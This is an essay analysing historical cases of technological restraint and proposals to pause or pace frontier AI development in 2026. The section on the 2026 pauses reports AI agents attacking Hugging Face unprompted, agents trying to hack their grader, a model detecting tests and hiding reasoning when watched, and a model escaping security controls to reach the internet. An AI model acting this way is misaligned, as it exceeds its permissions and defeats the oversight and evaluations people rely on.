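The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the historical analogies American officials used when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He found that policymakers pick analogies by "superficial similarities" (quoted in Hornstein, 2021, *Afghanistanization*) and favour events they remember vividly. Hornstein applies this to the Obama administration, whose officials kept comparing Afghanistan with Vietnam. Some Americans had concluded from Vietnam that the United States should have stayed out, others that it should have used overwhelming force from the start. Hornstein thinks both lessons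 influenced Obama, who sent more troops in order to leave sooner.

The United States Institute of Peace's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* describes a surface likeness between Cuba and Taiwan. Both are islands about 90 miles from a great power and under the protection of its rival. But Cuba was a distant ally that Soviet leaders did not want to risk a war for, while China's leaders regard taking Taiwan as a core national interest. The fact that the Soviet Union and the United States avoided war over Cuba therefore may not mean that China and the United States can do the same over Taiwan.

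Officials may also choose an analogy after choosing the policy. Mumford argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since the start of the "war on terror", leaders have increasingly used analogies to justify decisions instead of to reason about them.

### Four questions to ask

The following questions turn Hesse's and Bartha's conditions into a procedure for cases of restraint.

1. What exactly happened, who held back, and for how long?
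2. What caused it?
3. Does AI share those causes?
4. Would any difference between the cases weaken the causes, or make them work the other way?

Joy's favourite precedent is the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Two likely causes were that weaker countries could copy the weapons and that the United States already had nuclear ones. The first cause applies to AI to some extent, since rivals learn from American models, but the second does not, because the United States has no substitute for the most capable AI. The case is therefore weak evidence that the United States would unilaterally stop developing frontier AI, but better evidence that a country might give up a particular use of AI for which it has an alternative.

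Nuclear power shows why the fourth question matters, because building fewer reactors also slowed the technology's development. Korzekwa, of AI Impacts, isn't sure this would happen with AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems without deploying them widely. A ban on selling a new model would reduce its developer's revenue, but it would also free the chips that would have served customers. With enough money from investors, the developer could use those chips for research and progress faster.

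### Features that make restraint easier

The table compares AI with four older cases on seven features that people often say make restraint easier. A question mark means the entry is doubtful.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Geoengineering | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Yes: few laboratories could do the work | Yes: ten countries have acquired deliverable weapons | Partly: 34 countries have had reactors | No?: few researchers, but many governments could afford it | Partly?: few companies lead, but others follow closely |
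| Visible facilities | No: ordinary laboratories | Mostly: large plants, though South Africa hid its bombs | Yes: nobody can hide a power station | Yes?: spraying would take years of flights, but small tests are easy to hide | Partly: data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| No profit before completion | Yes: there were no products yet | Yes?: half a bomb protects nobody, but the reactors can sell electricity | Yes: an unfinished reactor earns nothing | Yes: companies have little to sell until governments want cooling | No: developers sell each model while building the next |
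| Public aversion | No?: most of the public alarm came later | Mixed: strong in Sweden by 1965, but several countries kept their weapons | Mixed: strong in Germany and Italy, weaker in France | Yes?: opponents stopped an experiment, but many people know little about it | Partly?: concern is growing, but so is use |
| Harms already seen | No | Yes: Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes: Chernobyl and Fukushima | No | Partly: serious incidents, but no catastrophe |
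| Checkable compliance | Partly: biologists saw each other's papers and requests for plasmids | Mostly: inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium | Yes | Yes?: satellites could detect large-scale spraying | Partly?: inspectors could count chips, but not easily tell what they are for |
| Harm grows with the number built | No: one organism could multiply | Yes?: but one bomb can destroy a city | Yes: two plants are about twice as risky as one | Yes?: but stopping suddenly adds a separate danger | No?: one system might be enough |

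Adding up the entries would be a mistake. Recombinant DNA clearly has only two of the seven features, but civilian scientists everywhere seem to have observed the moratorium. Nuclear power has at least five, but countries built hundreds of reactors.

Coal power is an even clearer exception. Countries built thousands of coal plants even though the plants are easy to see and inspect, they earn nothing until they are finished, and people have known for more than a century that the smoke is harmful. Visible facilities and checkable compliance make restraint easier to enforce, but they do little to make people want it. The final feature mostly affects how many breaches the world can tolerate.

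Maas and Korzekwa both doubt that past cases of restraint carry over easily to AI. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists three things that seem to have helped single actors hold back: a long development time with no profitable uses along the way, control by one institution, and public dislike of the technology. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

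Korzekwa expects social norms to have some power over AI, but he gives several reasons for pessimism. Climate scientists could make geoengineering taboo while few people worked on it, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Building a reactor soon becomes obvious, but a data centre training a new AI can look like one updating a search engine. He also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes AI more tempting to develop. And if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, norms and rules as effective as those for nuclear power would still not be enough.

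Korzekwa wrote in 2023 and Maas in 2022, so they were judging an earlier state of the industry. Their argument about profit is stronger now because developers have become more dependent on selling their models, but public aversion has changed in a way that weakens their case.

### The nuclear analogy in AI research

People compare AI with nuclear technology more than with anything else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works cover the early development of a powerful technology, military strategy, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

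Critics often object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing where the cases diverge. It also alerts people to what may fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

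She is right about concepts and proposals, because neither has to serve as a prediction. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country holds back because its rivals could sabotage its AI facilities. We can judge that idea without assuming that AI resembles a bomb. But a warning depends on shared causes. If a nuclear agreement failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, we can learn little about AI from its failure.

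Many of the works in the review consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most give reasons to doubt that anyone could copy it directly: the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI changes faster than international institutions do. The works on domestic safety are more optimistic and recommend that developers show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below agreed limits, as nuclear regulators require. This requirement carries over more easily because a government can impose it without a rival country's consent, although nobody can yet calculate the risk of an AI system the way engineers calculate that of a reactor.

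The review has its own selection effect. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, and excluded those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Most of the 43 works therefore come from people who already thought the comparison was worth making.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was an ambitious attempt to stop a nuclear arms race before it started. In March 1946, an American committee's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, leaving only the safer work to individual countries. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding penalties that no country could veto.

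The two sides disagreed about what should happen first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the authority was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while its rival was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before inspections began, which would have left the United States with no way to check that the Soviets weren't building any. At the end of 1946 a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

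Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to growing Cold War tension, countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

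The lesson for AI depends on why the Baruch Plan failed. If it failed because it preserved the American lead, then an agreement that froze AI at current capabilities might fail too, since it would also keep the United States ahead. The United States could try to fix this by sharing safety research or some of AI's benefits. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have been determined to get one whatever the United States offered. In that case better terms would not have helped, and we would need to know whether China's leaders are equally determined to develop advanced AI.

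An AI agreement is easier in one respect because the rivals are more evenly matched. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, whereas Chinese AI developers are just months behind American ones. A freeze would therefore leave a much smaller advantage in place, though in Gan's model an agreement between close rivals is harder to police.

Agreement on AI is also harder to reach because governments have not seen AI cause a disaster comparable to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when officials seriously considered proposals that would normally have sounded naive, yet even the shock of the bombings did not produce an agreement.

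### Where the analogy misleads policy

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project is misdirecting AI policy. The comparison has become common in government. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks people have paid too little attention to how the analogy applies to command and control, to safety, and to the Manhattan Project itself.

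Gibbons finds a useful similarity in command and control. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. Many Americans dislike giving one person so much power over nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when someone launches it, whereas Gibbons expects harm from AI to come later, when other people misuse a model that a company has released.

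That difference limits how far the remedy carries over. If a second person had to approve each release, a reckless executive could not act alone. But the rule would not stop criminals from using a model for an attack if everyone at the company had thought the model was safe.

The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme with one customer and a clear finishing point. AI companies sell products while still developing the technology, and there may be no single moment when somebody has won. The Manhattan Project was also a race against a rival that had effectively dropped out, so it is a doubtful model for competing with China.

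*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security research centre CISAC, warns that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. This objection assumes that the most important harms from AI will not be sudden, which people worried about losing control of superintelligence would dispute. Which comparison is better depends on the kind of danger AI poses, so we can't use either one to work out what that danger is.

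### Features that cut both ways

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could control who can train large models by controlling the chips, much as they control uranium and plutonium. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Developers can also copy a finished model anywhere, unlike a bomb.

Better algorithms create a further problem by reducing the number of chips needed to train a given AI model. Inspectors can use the same plutonium limit for decades, because physics sets a fairly stable minimum for a bomb of a given design. But if training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, it would take 25,000 chips in two years and about 3,000 in five. A limit on large clusters might work during a short pause but fail during a long one, unless governments kept lowering it. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's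 review, is more hopeful. He thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Commercial demand and public concern also push AI development in opposite directions. Developers can use the money from one model to build the next, so they have investors, employees and customers who want them to continue. But the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

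Public concern restrains a technology only if people have a way to act on it. Opponents of nuclear power could challenge each plant because each one needed a site and a licence. AI developers usually need no licence to train a model, but they need land and electricity for data centres, and local people can oppose their construction. Blocking data centres is an imprecise way to restrain AI, however, because they also run services that few people want to stop.

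The public might also accept a pause on training more readily than its heavy use of AI suggests, because people could keep using existing products. Most of the resistance would come from developers and their investors.

### Applying the questions to Asilomar

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA as a touchstone for everything from gene editing to AI. People made the comparison again in 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for slower development. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) points out that scientists gave the warning in the 1970s, while the heads of large companies are giving it now.

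We first have to say which outcome we want AI developers to repeat. In the Asilomar case, biologists deferred two types of experiment for about seven months, then resumed most of them with precautions. This case is relevant to a similar delay for a defined kind of AI training, but much less relevant to a ban lasting decades or a general slowdown in which companies keep working.

The likely causes include the small number of laboratories, their dependence on the NIH, the difficulty of publishing forbidden work, and the moratorium's narrow scope and short duration. Company representatives were among the 150 or so people at the conference (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*), but no company was yet selling a drug made with recombinant DNA.

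Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives a similar list of conditions for the moratorium on mirror life. Scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money was involved, the field was small, no country had staked its standing on creating mirror life first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. The article argues that AI meets none of these five conditions. But the biologists of 1974 stopped without agreeing that the harm would be uncontainable, so at least that condition is unnecessary. Mirror life is also years away, so scientists have not yet had much temptation to break the moratorium.

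AI shares some of the causes in a weaker form. A few companies lead the field, and some of their heads now say they want to slow down, which they were not saying when thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But the companies have no common funder like the NIH, and they have not agreed on what to stop. Quartz criticized a 2017 meeting on AI, also held at Asilomar, for producing general principles without agreement on which research was hazardous. AI also has no precaution that most developers trust and could adopt within months, comparable to the weakened bacteria that helped persuade biologists to resume.

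Competition also works differently in the two cases. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have struggled to publish, so other biologists' restraint reduced the reward for cheating. If most AI companies paused, the reward for cheating would increase, because a company that secretly continued could take the others' customers with a better model, unless customers or governments refused to buy it.

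People can agree on all these facts and still reach different estimates, because nobody knows which causes were necessary. Suppose a moratorium on AI training has a 5% chance of holding if the absence of profit was essential in 1974, and a 60% chance if it was not. Someone who gives a 50% chance that it was essential should put *r* at about 33%, while someone who gives a 90% chance should put it at about 11%. If *G*, the value of successful restraint, is three times *S*, the loss from refraining while others proceed, then restraint is worth trying when *r* is above 25%, so the first person would try it and the second would not.

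Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that a review board of ordinary residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from the same period, is a better model for AI than the scientists' meeting. The board included a nurse, a nun and an engineer, and Observer credits its clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that later settled in the city. The rules may have helped, but having Harvard and MIT nearby also helped attract the companies.

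The board shows that people without specialist training can examine a technical risk and reach a sensible decision. Its power came from the city's authority over laboratories within its borders. A city can refuse a data centre in the same way, but its residents would still face the risks of a model trained elsewhere. A similar board for AI would need the backing of a government that could control the developers.

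## Applying the steps to AI at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some training to work on safety, while continuing to release new models. These decisions provide some direct evidence about restraint on frontier AI, but they concern only a few weeks of work at two companies.

### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major developer stopped. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, and that an agency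 like the one that inspects nuclear facilities might eventually inspect the largest AI projects. OpenAI meant these proposals for future systems, and thought society was already managing the risks of existing ones about right.

The institute's 2023 letter had mainly asked for a pause. Its shorter statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

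In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Amodei wrote that agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Other companies, including his own, had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

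OpenAI also found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September the company paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

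Amodei's first essay on pacing also appeared that month. He cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason to slow down, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models under this plan.

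Amodei still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their risks to learning about human psychology from bacteria. In the formula's terms, he thinks a pause in 2023 would have left *pd* almost equal to *p0*. That may be true of technical research, but governments could have used the time to develop ways of tracking chips and testing models, which they still need.

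### The announcements of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes what Anthropic was doing and what Amodei, its chief executive, wanted the law to require. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress on safety fell short. The delay is technically a very narrow moratorium, since pretraining will not start automatically in January.

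While it waited, Anthropic also worked on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

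Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a delay of the same length now sacrifices about twice as much progress as it did a year earlier, but safety researchers also have about twice as much to keep up with.

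It is hard to check whether Anthropic really delayed anything. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that quoted the announcement, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date. But Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement to them could have had legal consequences. Anthropic therefore probably didn't invent the delay, although this doesn't show how much the delay cost.

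Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

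A fixed wait slows fast development much more than slow development. Suppose each model could design the next in 90 days, and research stopped completely during the wait. A 90-day wait would cut new generations from four a year to two, while a 14-day wait would cut them to about three and a half. If each generation took 360 days, a 90-day wait would slow progress by a fifth. In practice, researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

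Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that society should limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, even if developers align it perfectly. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

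OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower numbers are better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

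The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's proposal is clearer about who would enforce it. He wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and the government to be able to block training or deployment when capability advances without enough improvement in safety.

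### What rivals and governments did meanwhile

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the September essay, and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have since given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Companies continued to release new models. Anthropic released two on 9 November, while it was delaying its next one. By early December, the latest frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories followed. In 2025 it had changed its safety rules to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk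 system without them. That clause limits how much OpenAI can lose by being careful, but it also means that one careless competitor could lead OpenAI to weaken its precautions.

President Trump rejected the September proposal. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI, wins. Later that month, his government and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. The United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement required anyone to slow AI development.

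Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation is partly fair, because the plan calls for both cooperation and tighter controls on exports to China.

The American government may still change course. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic victories in the November elections made safety legislation more likely. At the end of the month, Congress was negotiating three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and other technology, all of which Amodei supports. The bills would make it harder for China to catch up but would not slow American developers.

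### The main proposals compared

Some proposals go much further than those of the two companies. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, favours a delay until 2040. A *hardwired* pause would build the restriction into the chips used for training. For example, the chips might need a licence code to work together in large numbers, and the code would expire unless officials renewed it. Carlsmith cites a proposal by Scher and colleagues for a treaty in which the United States and China would voluntarily agree to halt further progress.

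The third column lists who would have to take part for each measure to work as intended.

| Measure | What stops | Who has to take part | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | No fixed length | OpenAI's own judgement |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |
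| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Anthropic | 14 days per model | The date |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | The same use | Every American frontier developer | 60 to 90 days per model | The date |
| OpenAI's proposed limit | Development beyond a set distance from human ability | Every frontier developer | Indefinite | Nothing, but the limit can rise |
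| AI Futures' delay | Development of superintelligence | Every country able to build it | About 13 years | The date |
| Hardwired pause | Large training runs on restricted chips | Chipmakers and the governments that regulate them | As long as the restriction remains in the chips | Officials unlock the chips |
| International agreement | Development of superintelligence | The United States, China and any other capable country | Indefinite | In the 2025 statement, scientific consensus and public support |

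A company can begin the first three measures immediately, but it also judges whether it has kept its promise. Anthropic's waiting period exempts research on alignment and security, and the company decides which projects qualify. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so even an honest manager may be unsure which projects qualify. Evaluators inside the company could help by checking which projects use the new model.

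A hardwired pause depends less on promises, but it can't restrict chips that companies already own. If total computing power grew fourfold in a year and every new chip had the restriction, it would cover three quarters of all capacity by the end of the year. The remaining quarter would be today's entire stock, which is enough to train today's best models and perhaps better ones. Governments would therefore need to track older chips as well.

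The longest proposals need the most parties and the strongest verification. The New Indian Express makes this objection to Amodei's proposed international speed limit on self-improvement, which he models on the Cold War missile agreements. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see how quickly its AI is improving. The newspaper considers the 1963 test ban treaty a better precedent, because it banned nuclear tests in the air, underwater and in space but not underground, where they were harder to detect. A first AI agreement might similarly limit things inspectors can count, such as chips in one place, and leave research methods for later.

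### The case for being able to stop

Carlsmith distinguishes deciding to stop from acquiring the ability to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". Someone can support building the brakes without yet favouring a stop. He argues that safety research takes time, so if developers can't make the next generation of AI safe in the time available, they need to be able to delay it. Even if AI systems do most of the research, they need time too.

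He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by several years. He estimates the harm from delay using two risks that superintelligence might remove. An average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much future generations count. He finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for each of the first few years, when researchers can solve the easier problems, but not for decades.

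International agreement is harder in the real world, but Carlsmith thinks people give up on it too quickly. In one example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and only 10% if neither rushes. This is a trust dilemma, because a country that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. A government that says its rival is bound to cheat can therefore help bring about the race it predicts. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation, since governments already require detailed safety evidence from airlines and nuclear plants.

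Carlsmith wants checks at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause after which everybody races again. Officials could adjust the standards as they learn more. These checks resemble OpenAI's thresholds, but he thinks it should be illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met the standard.

*The Closing Window* argues that the ability to restrain AI is eroding. One technical reason, according to Carlsmith, is that any computers an agreement fails to control become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

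The ability to recognise when to stop may be eroding too. Astra often recognised when it was being tested, and OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Commercial pressure is another possible cause. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and it now has many more investors who would lose money if it stopped for long. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, so investors apparently didn't expect it to do much harm, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

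Restraint may have become more politically feasible during 2026, though. Several company leaders now ask for regulation, evaluators have begun working inside some laboratories, and voters are more concerned. If technical control is getting harder while political support is growing, the best time to act is as soon as there is enough support to pass a workable law, because officials might be unable to enforce a stronger law passed later.

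### How restraint could backfire

Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but describes several ways restraint could make things worse. His main concern is that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power. An agency able to stop every unauthorised project in the world would need great authority, and if it also approved new projects, it might control the most powerful technology in existence. Carlsmith worries especially about agreements that permit safety research and further development, because countries might have to share secret methods so that a joint body could judge them. A complete halt would avoid some of these problems but might not last.

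Restraint could also let authoritarian governments catch up. Amodei gives this as the first of three objections to a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His others are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi agrees that China is a reasonable concern, but thinks the American lead is large enough to manage it. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

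A badly designed rule could fail to improve safety and cause a backlash that makes people less willing to accept a better one. A pause could also create an overhang. Governments might try to enforce an agreement with cyberattacks or bombing, which could start a war between great powers. Other dangers may grow during a pause, for example if existing AI helps people make biological weapons faster than it helps others defend against them.

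Some opponents of a pause share Bostrom's worry that development might never restart. The decades without new orders for American reactors make this believable, but biologists resumed recombinant DNA work after seven months. Whether work restarts seems to depend on who decides and what they stand to gain. OpenAI had strong reasons to resume training, so its pauses are weak evidence that a government would end a long moratorium.

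People who fear that a stop would become permanent should want an end date, and those who fear a rival should want the right to withdraw if inspectors find cheating. Both provisions make an agreement easier to sign but also easier to leave. A two-year stop could expire just as researchers found a serious problem, so legislators might allow one extension if independent evaluators reported specific evidence of danger.

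### Numbers in the formula

We can now put numbers into the formula:

V = r[(p0 − pd)L − dB] − (1 − r)S

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI development goes ahead now, and a 6% chance if it goes ahead after five years. Let the benefits forgone in one year be 1 unit. A catastrophe costs 200 units, and refraining while others proceed costs 1. All these numbers are invented. If restraint holds, its value is

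G = (0.10 − 0.06) × 200 − 5 × 1 = 3

and the whole formula becomes

V = 3r − (1 − r)

This is positive when *r* is above 25%, so restraint can be worth trying even if it is almost three times as likely to fail as to hold.

Now suppose five years of waiting would reduce the risk only to 8%. The reduction is worth 4 units, less than the 5 units of lost benefits, so *G* is −1. *V* is also −1 whatever *r* is, and a perfectly enforced agreement would do as much harm as a failed one.

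| Risk after five years (*pd*) | Value if restraint holds (*G*) | Lowest chance of holding that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 17% |
| 6% | 3 | 25% |
| 7% | 1 | 50% |
| 8% | −1 | None |

A difference of two percentage points in *pd* can thus change the decision, and nobody can estimate *pd* nearly that precisely. Risk has to fall by more than half a percentage point a year on average, which is within the range that Carlsmith gives. A fall from 10% to 6% over five years is 0.8 points a year, and a fall to 8% is 0.4.

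The best length for a delay depends on whether safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate. If the risk fell by the same proportion every year and reached 6% after five years, it would be about 2.7% after 13 years, when AI Futures' delay would end. *G* for that delay would be about 1.7 units, less than the 3 units from a five-year delay, and the best length would be about seven years. But if a catastrophe counted as a loss of 2,000 units, because future generations were given more weight, the best length would be about 30 years. So people who agree about how fast safety research progresses can still disagree about whether to delay until 2040.

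A six-week delay has a much lower threshold. Even if the world lost all the benefits of AI development during those weeks, the loss would be about 0.12 units, which a fall in risk of 0.06 percentage points would justify. Anthropic controls its own model, so *r* is 1 if we consider only that model, but then we can count only the fall in risk from that model. The delay does little to reduce the risks from other developers' models unless it persuades those developers to slow down too.

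We can use the same numbers to show why brakes might be worth building before anybody wants to use them. Suppose someone thinks *pd* is 8% and opposes stopping, but sees a 30% chance that new evidence within a year will lower it to 4%. *G* would then be 7. With no preparation, restraint might have a 20% chance of holding, which would make it worth 0.6 units. With chip tracking, evaluators and legal authority in place, the chance might be 75%, which would make it worth 5. The preparation is therefore worth 30% of the difference, or about 1.3 units, to someone who would vote against a pause today. This leaves out the danger that officials will misuse the brakes, which someone worried about concentrated power would subtract.

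### Which terms people disagree about

Much of the argument about restraint becomes clearer when we assign each claim to a term.

| Term | One view | A contrasting view |
|---|---|---|
| *r*, the chance that restraint holds | Carlsmith: expecting rivals to defect can make them defect, so keep trying | Amodei: a full pause is infeasible |
| *p0*, the risk now | OpenAI: even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control | Trump: fear of AI is a hoax |
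| *pd*, the risk after waiting | Amodei: another year or two could greatly reduce the risk | thezvi: careful company practices will not be enough |
| *L*, the cost of catastrophe | Carlsmith: future generations count heavily | Bostrom's model: count only people alive now |
| *d*, the length of the delay | Anthropic: weeks | AI Futures: until 2040 |
| *B*, yearly benefits forgone | 80,000 Hours: existing models could already transform science and medicine | Amodei: AI could cure most major diseases within ten years |
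| *S*, the cost of refraining while others proceed | thezvi: the American lead leaves room for caution | Trump: whoever wins AI wins |

If *p0* is only 1%, even removing all the risk would gain 2 units, less than the 5 units lost in a five-year delay. Someone who believes *p0* is that low should oppose the delay even if China would certainly join it, so their case does not depend on the argument about a race.

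For people who take the danger seriously, *S* often matters most. In the original example, increasing *S* from 1 to 9 raises the required chance of success from 25% to 75%. The New Indian Express reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. That implies a very large *S*, unless he also thinks losing control of AI would be worse.

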